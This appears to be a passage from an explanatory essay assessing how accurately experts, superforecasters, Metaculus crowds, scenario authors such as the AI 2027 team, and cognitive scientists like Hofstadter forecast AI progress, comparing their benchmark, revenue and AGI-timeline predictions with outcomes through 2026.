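For the far larger XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters in 2022 to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and to answer many shorter-term questions. Over four stages, participants forecast alone and then in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to change each other's minds. The organisers paid for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. On questions that will not resolve for decades, they rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers.

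The experts were not a random sample of their fields. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

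Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
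| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The Olympiad is a contest for the best secondary-school mathematicians, and AI systems reached gold level in July 2025.

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that assumes the outcomes were independent. Better language models drove all four, so the evidence for the experts is much weaker than that. The experts also did poorly in absolute terms, since they gave three of the four outcomes no more than a 25% chance.

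In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast for the 2024 MATH score was only 55%, because they had missed Minerva, which came out close to the stage's deadline. Later, at least one forecaster in the tournament quoted Steinhardt's first-year results and took them "as a warning to not underestimate future progress". The superforecasters raised their forecasts, but not by enough. One participant recalled that many of them suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had ended in disappointment before. That suspicion was sensible for generalists and had served well for decades, but it gave them a reason to discount the results that should have led them to raise their forecasts further.

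Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. The experts' advantage on AI disappeared partly because they overestimated progress in climate technology by more than the superforecasters did. Experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the result was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields but were more accurate only on AI. AI experts may have known more about AI, or specialists may tend to expect quick progress in their own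 field, and AI happened to progress quickly.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. It may have beaten the no-change rule but did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that move slowly, so the result is weak evidence of how either rule would have performed on AI questions alone. A no-change rule applied to MATH before Minerva, for example, would have predicted 7%, which was worse than anyone's forecast.

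The Institute also asked educated members of the public the questions. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would place a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

The XPT was partly meant to test whether accuracy over two or three years could identify the people to trust about 2100. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute found that correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero.

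People who were very worried about AI and people who were not gave similar answers to most of the shorter-run questions. The test may therefore have been too weak to show whether either group deserves more trust, since identical predictions for 2024 would turn out equally accurate. A useful test would need near-term questions on which the two groups disagree.

Four months of argument did not bring the experts and superforecasters together either. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' judgment to converge on good forecasts. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find the failure less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier when there is less risk of an embarrassing result. In support, they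 report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Those believers also overestimated how worried the other participants were. Some participants give more practical explanations. The work took longer than they had expected, and replies to their arguments could take more than a week, by which time they had forgotten what they had written.

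Long-run forecasts also depended heavily on definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060. The question defined this as a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test (a conversation with judges who are trying to expose the machine), answer expert questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. A later questionnaire defined general AI as cheap systems that could fully substitute for human labour, or that transformed the economy as much, and superforecasters gave it a 13% chance by 2070. The two results are consistent only if those superforecasters thought a machine could pass all four tests and still be far from replacing workers.

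Members of the public were even more sensitive to wording. Their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million when the question asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of a percentage. Nobody has tested whether the experts' and superforecasters' estimates would also have fallen.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to forecast the state of AI a year later, and 421 responded. Most came through the site's newsletter and its posts on X, and they were not a typical group. Epoch AI, which scored the results with AI Digest, reports that half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, about 17 years earlier than the median in the 2023 survey of researchers. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

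| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 matches a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
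| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were much better than those of 2021, and they did not consistently underestimate progress, since the median on SWE-bench was too high. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close based on a result of 66.3%, but later corrected the result to 72.6%, which makes the forecast almost 13 points too low.

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath depended on people who answered after a major result was announced. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, a mid-2025 check on the same survey, found that this score was already above the median end-of-2025 forecast among people who had answered before the announcement. Respondents who had seen o3's score brought the overall median up to 40%. They judged further progress well,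 but the score they started from was twelve times as high as the one available to earlier respondents.

Many respondents explained their Cybench forecasts by saying that AI companies would hesitate to publish high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Others said the test was hard and did not consider how fast scores were rising. A few RE-Bench forecasts were above 1.82, the highest average that Epoch AI thinks possible given the limits of each task, so those respondents had probably not checked for a limit.

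Epoch AI compared only medians with results, so its comparison doesn't show whether individual respondents allowed for enough uncertainty. In a separate exercise, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked people for 90% intervals and found the intervals too narrow. Steinhardt similarly judged that the XPT's AI experts gave reasonable central forecasts for MATH but set their upper limits too low.

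The survey's respondents did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They forecast that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (a month's revenue multiplied by twelve) would reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey itself, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Most of the error came from not foreseeing that revenue would grow nearly fivefold in a year.

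They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. OpenAI raised the ratings for cybersecurity (which they had forecast at 60%), autonomous action (65%), and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons (30%). The average Brier score for these three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, although three questions are too few to show much. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, forecasting 2% when the result was about 0.6%.

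Cotra placed third among the 421 despite making errors in both directions. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports overestimating progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath and underestimating revenue, with a forecast of $17 billion. These errors are the opposite of the usual complaint that people are too timid about benchmarks and too excited about practical use.

As in the XPT, long-run views did not predict accuracy. Epoch AI split the respondents by whether they expected HLMI before 2030. Those who did gave higher benchmark forecasts and were slightly less accurate, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

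### LEAP and Todd's scoring

The Forecasting Research Institute began LEAP in June 2025 to collect the same kind of forecast every month through 2028. The panel has more than 300 experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Its members are far more eminent than AI Digest's readers, but on the questions that have resolved, they often expected slower change than occurred.

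Todd, a member of the panel since August 2025, scored a selection of these forecasts in October 2026, along with Todd's own.

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
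| Share of work done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The third row uses a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR rates tasks by how long they take a human expert and finds the task length at which a model succeeds in a given share of attempts.

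Todd's forecasts for both benchmarks were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical LEAP forecast was further off than the table suggests. Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected AI to have all but solved FrontierMath by the end of 2030, but AI did so in 2026. In August 2025, Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026. The median respondent to AI Digest's survey had correctly forecast 40% for the end of 2025.

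No single kind of expert accounted for the errors. The Institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists across 408 pairs of forecasts and found significant differences in 32 (7.8%), when chance alone would produce about 5%. In LEAP, people from industry forecast much the same as everyone else, which is some evidence against the worry that ESPAI's dates are too late because few people from the leading companies answer it. But only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry members work for one of five leading companies, and their views could differ from the rest without showing up in the group's median.

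Todd blames the slow forecasts partly on uncertainty about whether the faster progress of 2024 would last. In early 2025 this was still unclear, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new one. Hedging this way is reasonable for a single forecast, but when many people do it on many questions, their forecasts will all be too slow if the faster trend continues, as it did.

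Todd both chose the sample and scored it, which limits what the result can prove. Todd made five formal forecasts on the panel. Three fell within the stated intervals, and two were far too slow. Todd also scored year-end forecasts in October, when none could yet have proved too high. Todd acknowledges that one median forecast, $225 billion for the revenue of the leading AI companies, may turn out to be an overestimate. Forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment. The table omits this because there was no miss to show.

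The choice of questions causes a similar problem in all these exercises. Steinhardt's group had created MATH, and AI Digest chose topics to track a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. People write forecasting questions about benchmarks on which AI does poorly and developers are working hard, and scores on such benchmarks tend to rise quickly. The finding that forecasters underestimated AI therefore applies mainly to measures that developers are trying to improve. For those measures it is well supported, since different organisers using different forecasters reached it over five years. However, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected progress to be too fast.

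One remedy is to write down in advance both what AI will do and what it will not. At the start of 2026 Cotra listed five things AI probably would do by the end of the year and five it probably would not, and expected to be right on about four of each. One item on the first list was solving the hardest problem in the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. *Hurtling Through 2026* (2026), a mid-year check, reports that several systems achieved perfect scores in July. The second list included making a long text-adventure game as good as the best human-made ones, which AI had not done by mid-year. It also included writing, from scratch, a mathematics or theoretical computer science paper good enough for a leading journal or conference. AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October, which makes that last forecast very hard to defend.

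LEAP's members also forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a forecasting test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033. In the summer of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best models had probably matched superforecasters.

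*Not So Fast* (2026), published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this. It objects that ForecastBench compares new models with answers that superforecasters gave in 2024, using a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable every month. The company has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is fair, and a new contest in which people and models answer the same questions at the same time would settle it. The panel also forecast when AI would win, and drawing level falls short of that. If AI did win such a contest in 2027, that would still be earlier than all three median forecasts.

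## Forecasts updated continuously: how fast and how far they moved

Forecasts that can be revised on any day can show whether opinion changed gradually or suddenly, which surveys and tournaments cannot, because they record it on only a few dates. On Metaculus, people enter a probability distribution for when an event will happen and revise it whenever they like, and the site combines the entries, giving more weight to forecasters with better records. A few individual modellers also publish their revised dates, usually with their reasons.

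### Metaculus before ChatGPT

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* opened on 18 January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper. According to Alexander's summary, a single AI must pass the SAT (an American university entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games, pass a Turing test and explain its choices to the judges. A harder question, on "general" AI, requires a system to answer questions on any subject at expert level, pass programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. The two median forecasts have mostly moved together, so they probably reflect opinion about AI in general more than about particular tasks.

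The median forecast for weakly general AI started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after GPT-3. It then rose by about 15 years, for no reason that Alexander could find. Around April 2022 it fell steeply again, to a date earlier than 2033. It hardly moved after ChatGPT or GPT-4.

Most forecasters who explained the April fall in their comments cited PaLM as evidence that more spending could produce better models. In May, Google's sister company DeepMind described Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Both results appeared in technical papers, which Metaculus forecasters read but most people do not. When ChatGPT gave the public its first direct experience of a capable model seven months later, these forecasters had already accounted for most of what it could do. The researchers surveyed by ESPAI, by contrast, did not substantially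 change their date for human-level AI until the survey after ChatGPT.

PaLM less clearly justified such a large fall. One forecaster conceded that the results were predictable but said they still removed uncertainty. That is a good reason for a small revision. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that larger models will keep improving, and puts the chance of general AI by 2035 at 60% if they do and 20% if they don't. The forecaster's overall probability is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%. Confirmation that the models keep improving raises it by only eight points, to 60%.

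Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, offered a better explanation for the size of the fall. Dramatic results prompt people to reopen a question, and they revise their forecasts because they have thought harder about it. Kokotajlo had not revisited this forecast for almost two years before April and May 2022. The median therefore included many old answers, and it could lag behind the field for months, then jump when those forecasters returned. A forecaster ranked in the site's top 100 agreed that the crowd had been badly out of line with progress before the fall.

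Metaculus forecasts are informative, but less so on AI than on other subjects. Alexander cites forecaster Vasco Grilo's analysis of 1,373 resolved yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The crowd beat a simple formula based on past frequencies by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on the AI ones. The margin on AI may be smaller because Metaculus chooses harder questions about it.

### The 2026 values

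Longterm Wiki, a reference site, stores copies of pages that it cites, and these fill some gaps in the record for the harder question.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI, median | Range holding the middle 50% | General AI, median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | October 2027 | December 2025 to March 2032 | July 2032 | Metaculus |
| Later in 2025 | April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 | | Metaculus |
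| Early 2026 | June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 | | Metaculus |
| February 2026 | | | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| March 2026 | | | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

The crowd in effect became more optimistic about the remaining years, even though its median date for weakly general AI moved from October 2027 to June 2028. In early 2025 it gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by late December. When that didn't happen, the passage of time alone should have moved the median to around 2029, the date by which the old forecast gave a 62.5% chance (the lost 25% plus half of the remaining 75%).

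AI systems that prove new theorems and write working software can handle university entrance exams and ambiguous sentences, so the date now depends on the definition's other requirements. On a prediction market titled *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet on "no" because of two of these requirements, the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and the demand for a unified system. Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, the harder question, requires a direct demonstration or a credible statement from the developers. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts the author picks settle it by majority vote. Even in 2022, the top-100 forecaster was more doubtful that anybody would put an AI through all the tests than that an AI could pass them.

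The Metaculus dates are also hard to reconcile with each other. In July 2026, forecasters expected superintelligent AI 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI gives January 2030, which puts superintelligent AI ten months before the median for general AI. Different people answered the questions, and adding medians is only a rough method. But the order makes sense if forecasters expect the Lego set or the formal demonstration to delay the general AI question's resolution until after AI has far surpassed people at mental work. Neither date is a good forecast of when machines will match people at every task.

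### Cotra's revisions

Cotra's 2020 model for Open Philanthropy forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, and was meant to be less affected by mood than a crowd's guess. Cotra defined the term in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. The model starts from the computation needed to train a system with the computing power of a human brain, then estimates when somebody would pay for that much, given falling prices, growing budgets and more efficient algorithms. The average result was 2052, and Cotra's own median was about 2050.

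By August 2022, Cotra had shortened the median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). Cotra also raised the probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, roughly tripling the odds. By Alexander's count, only about one and a half of Cotra's four reasons for the change were that language models were more impressive than expected.

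The other two reasons were corrections Cotra could have made in 2020. Cotra had then pictured a system able to do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 Cotra thought it would be enough to automate AI research, because faster AI research would soon automate the rest. Cotra had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. At the rate the model assumed prices would fall, making up that difference would take about eight years, though growing budgets and better algorithms would shorten the time.

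According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation. Cotra's largest error was assuming that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the true rate was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a fourfold gain, and 200% to more than 200-fold. Cotra had warned that the algorithmic part of the model had received the least work.

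A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that none of Cotra's 2022 reasons was simply a higher estimate of algorithmic progress. The reader suspected that social pressure had driven the revision, but admitted to having no proof. Cotra had described social pressures in both directions in 2022. A large revision makes the earlier view look unreasonable, which encourages small ones. But nearly all the criticism Cotra heard was that 2050 was too late, which encouraged an earlier forecast, though most economists and machine-learning researchers would probably have called 2050 too early.

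In January 2026 Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully take over AI research by the end of the year, and a 5% chance of AI that outperforms top human experts, according to Planned Obsolescence. Some other forecasters, including people who usually expect faster progress than Cotra, thought 10% was slightly high.

A more ordinary forecast from the same month looked too low within weeks. Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast the length of software task that the best model would complete half the time at the end of 2026. The best figure then was about five hours, and Cotra's median for December was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that a model released in February reached about 12 hours and had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of METR's 19 tasks that take people over eight hours. Cotra's new guess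 for December was more than 100 hours. The estimate for the February model is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks that long.

Cotra had seen signs that the task length was doubling faster than its long-run rate of slightly under twice a year, and had raised the median from about 20 hours to 24 to allow for them. Doubling every four months would turn five hours into 40 in a year. The 24-hour median was the same kind of hedge between an old trend and a new one that Todd blamed for the slow forecasts on LEAP.

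### The AI 2027 authors

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and build superhuman AI within a few years. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write it. Eli Lifland, a superforecaster, was also a co-author. Alexander writes Astral Codex Ten, and as a co-author he is not a neutral judge of the group.

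The title *AI 2027* named the authors' single most likely year. Their medians were later, because a forecast of this kind has a long tail of late dates. In early 2026 several newspapers compared the old most likely year with the new median, which made the delay look larger than it was. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the authors' past medians for AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 when the scenario appeared to the end of 2030 in January 2026, a delay of about two and a half years, most of which had happened by August 2025. Lifland's record includes a reason for almost every change.

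| Date | Lifland's median | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | |
| July 2022 | 2050 | Underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Forgotten; probably GPT-4 and Cotra's revision |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Forgotten; partly time spent with people who expected AI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from the group's own model; high RE-Bench scores |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Final results from that model |
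| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model; evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |

Forecasters update on evidence when something happens in the world, like the MATH result, and update from rethinking when they reconsider facts they already had. Much of Lifland's table shows updates from rethinking, since correcting a model improves the argument while using mostly old data. Rethinking can also happen without any new event. One forecaster commenting on *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) described their views as between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked more closely at their own numbers and moved to slightly later dates in the same discussion.

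The group's dates moved earlier again in the spring. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An AI company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The medians for expert-level AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. Most of the changes were based on evidence, such as new models that kept to METR's fast trend. But Kokotajlo also made a judgment, after a new model impressed him, to cut the length of task that an Automated Coder must handle from three years of human work to one. If the length of task AI can handle doubles every four months, that judgment alone makes the date about six months earlier.

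### How the authors graded themselves

The AI Futures Project also checks its scenario against events, which few forecasters do. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* calculated that at the pace observed so far, full automation of coding would arrive in mid-2028 and superintelligence in mid-2030. In April 2026 the project put that pace at about 65% of the scenario's, and by August it had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. It also listed misses: China had not merged its AI projects, the leading American companies were less secure than the scenario had assumed, and a poll on public concern about AI had barely moved.

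The 65% figure combines measures that differed widely. The blog Second Thoughts objected that, by the authors' own figures, AI had given software work only 17% of the speed-up they had predicted. The 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. One author replied that the companies' revenue, which had been at 80% of the prediction, had since overtaken it.

In August the authors also decided to assume that progress would be as fast as technically possible, with no government slowdown. Until then some had tried to allow for delays and others had not, so the August and November dates are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

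### November 2026

METR then reported that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up reached five months earlier than in the scenario. In August, Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. That forecast has a Brier score above 0.92.

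All of the authors now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher", good enough to replace a company's whole human research staff, in 2027. Kokotajlo's median had been the end of 2028, and Lifland's about 2030. They also give expert-level AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. This time press coverage came only nine days later, when Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported the new forecasts on the defence news site Defense One.

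In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agreed with the direction of these updates but complained that many of them "feel like people fixing their failure to update previously". Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, and Zvi asked what anyone had expected METR to find. Zvi puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### The test of predictable revisions

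Zvi's complaint rests on a rule of probability. Let p be a forecaster's probability today that an event will happen by a fixed date, and p′ the probability the same forecaster will hold in a year. If the forecaster's beliefs are consistent, then

p = E[p′]

where E[p′] is the average of the values p′ might take, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is. A forecaster at 30% who is sure of being at 40% next year already believes in the evidence that will cause the change, and should say 40% now.

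The rule allows a forecaster to think one direction is more likely, as long as the less likely move would be proportionally larger. Someone at 30% may see an 80% chance of rising to 35% and a 20% chance of falling to 10%, because 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 10 = 30.

Median dates can drift without breaking the rule. If a forecaster thinks AI has the same chance of arriving each year, provided it has not arrived already, the median stays the same number of years away until AI arrives. Platt's "30 years away" could be an honest forecast on that view. Time passing without AI pushes the median date later, so it cannot justify a run of revisions to earlier dates.

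Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of that would be 1 in 32. Kokotajlo's median moved earlier from 2070 to 2050, 2030, 2029 and 2027, then later to 2028, the end of 2029, 2030 and the end of 2030, then earlier again in April and November 2026. The first two medians are reconstructed from other probabilities. His ten moves changed direction only twice, and random moves would change direction two or fewer times about 9% of the time. Two of the later moves are so small that they may not reflect a new opinion. Counting each of them as part of the move before it raises the probability to 23%.

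These patterns weakly suggest that both forecasters revised too slowly. Cotra, Lifland, Kokotajlo and the Metaculus crowd were all watching the same industry, so their moves to earlier dates count as roughly one surprise. If progress had stalled in 2023, the same cautious revisions would now look wise. The Metaculus crowd made a different mistake when its forecast rose after GPT-3, reversing most of an earlier revision without any news to justify it. The next drop reversed that rise.

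Uncertainty should also shrink as evidence comes in. An author at the AI Futures Project said that "in expectation it should go down or else we're messing something up", but that it could grow if AI turned out to be further off. The Metaculus range for weakly general AI narrowed from more than six years in early 2025 to about three in July 2026, though it widened once in between.

The November revision is a harder case for the forecasters. In April they had written that they put little weight on the views of company researchers they respected, who expected automated AI research sooner than they did. In August, three methods of dating the Automated Coder gave similar answers, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, although the same people had chosen the inputs to all three. Lifland still set his overall forecast later than the model's, partly to allow for undiscovered errors, but the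 error that METR's report exposed was in the opposite direction.

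## Written statements and bets by psychologists and cognitive scientists

The statements by psychologists and cognitive scientists that people still quote come from a few authors who were already famous, and they cannot be treated as representative of the profession. But they include the authors' reasoning, which a survey median leaves out, so a reader can see where an argument went wrong.

Essays by psychologists and cognitive scientists usually combine a prediction about what machines will be able to do with an argument that machines do these things without understanding what their words mean. Later events can show whether the prediction was right, but the argument can still hold if the prediction was wrong.

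### Hofstadter on chess and music

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about how minds could arise from simple mechanical processes, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter answered ten questions about the future of AI. One was whether a chess program would ever beat everyone. He thought not, because any program able to do that would have general intelligence and would not be only a chess player. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which played only chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

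Melanie Mitchell explains how Hofstadter came to this view in her 2019 book on AI, which commenters quote at length in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*. Experiments had shown that strong chess players recognise types of position and the plans they call for, whereas programs search through enormous numbers of moves. His friend Eliot Hearst, a psychology professor and chess champion, concluded that programs without this ability would never reach the top. The findings about people were correct, but Deep Blue reached the top by searching on much faster hardware.

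Hofstadter made a similar forecast about music. He thought a program could write music like Chopin's only after living in the world and feeling what a person feels, and he told Mitchell he would have staked his life on it. Then he came across EMI, a program that composed in the style of dead composers. At the Eastman School of Music he had a pianist play a little-known Chopin mazurka and one by EMI, and asked the audience which was which. Many of the theory and composition faculty got it wrong. The result shook Hofstadter, though one vote on one pair of pieces is weak evidence of how good EMI was in general.

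In May 2014 he told about 20 Google engineers that he had been "dead wrong" about chess and that he was terrified. Until recently he had thought human-level AI had no chance of arriving in his lifetime or his children's.

### Translation and nonsense questions

In January 2018 Douglas Hofstadter published "The Shallowness of Google Translate" in *The Atlantic*. *Douglas Hofstadter on the limitations of machine translation* (2018) reproduces one of his test passages, which describes a couple who own two of everything: "his car and her car, his towels and her towels". French possessives agree with the thing owned, so "his car" and "her car" are both *sa voiture*. A translator has to notice that the contrast is lost and express it another way, which Google Translate did not do.

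Hofstadter predicted that machines would translate novels and jokes well only once they had ideas, emotions and experiences like ours, which he believed was extremely far off. The forecast is hard to check because a critic who dislikes a machine's translation can blame the missing emotions, while one who admires it can say none were needed. *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018), a blog reply from the following week, accepted much of the criticism of Google Translate but not the claim that such systems make an "end run" around intelligence. It compared these systems to aircraft, which fly without working the way birds do.

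Four years later, Hofstadter himself counted fast translation of "complex, highly idiomatic passages" among the astonishing achievements of neural networks. His June 2022 essay for *The Economist*, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, also lists self-driving cars and music in the style of famous composers. He had not expected to see any of these in his lifetime.

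The essay is better known for its questions to GPT-3. Hofstadter and a colleague, David Bender, asked when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and GPT-3 gave a date in October 2017. They asked how many parts the Andromeda galaxy would break into if someone dropped a grain of salt on it, and GPT-3 answered that the number would be infinite. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", because GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. He concluded that it had no concepts, only a vast store of text to draw on.

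He did not predict that later systems would keep failing such questions, and he allowed that networks combining language with sight, hearing and physical action might eventually recognise an absurd question. His only forecast was that consciousness was at least decades away. He asked readers not to hold him to it, because his record was unimpressive and the world was changing faster than he had expected.

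Language models soon learned to handle the absurd questions without having bodies. A commenter on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense* reported that ChatGPT answered Hofstadter's examples correctly, and *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk* reports the same result for some of them on GPT-4. These were casual checks, but nobody in either discussion seems to have found the results surprising. *Contra Hofstadter* also argues that GPT-3 itself could tell sense from nonsense, because it answered "yo be real" to silly questions when its instructions invited it to. On this view, Hofstadter and Bender mistook GPT-3's default behavior, which was to play along, for the limit of what it could do.

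Part of Hofstadter's criticism remained valid after the examples stopped working. According to the same discussion, the models behind ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot still often made things up. He was right that a system can be fluent about a subject without any reliable way to tell where its knowledge ends, and that most users would not notice because they ask ordinary questions.

### The 2023 reversal

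A year after the *Economist* essay, Hofstadter said in an interview, transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, that he had once expected machines to take hundreds of years to come even remotely near the human mind. Asked how soon they would overtake people, he said that part of him thought five years, part of him thought 20, and part of him had no idea. He said his core beliefs were collapsing.

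The design of the models surprised him most. In his theory, a self arises from a "strange loop", in which a system comes to know itself by observing itself. Language models are feed-forward, meaning that signals pass through the network in one direction, with no loops, and he would never have thought that deep thinking could come from such a design. Commenters replied that a loop exists outside the network. The model produces a word, adds it to the text, and reads the whole text again before producing the next, much as a person thinks by writing notes and rereading them. This loop may reconcile the models with his theory, but his forecast of the timing was still wrong, because he had not expected such a simple loop to achieve so much.

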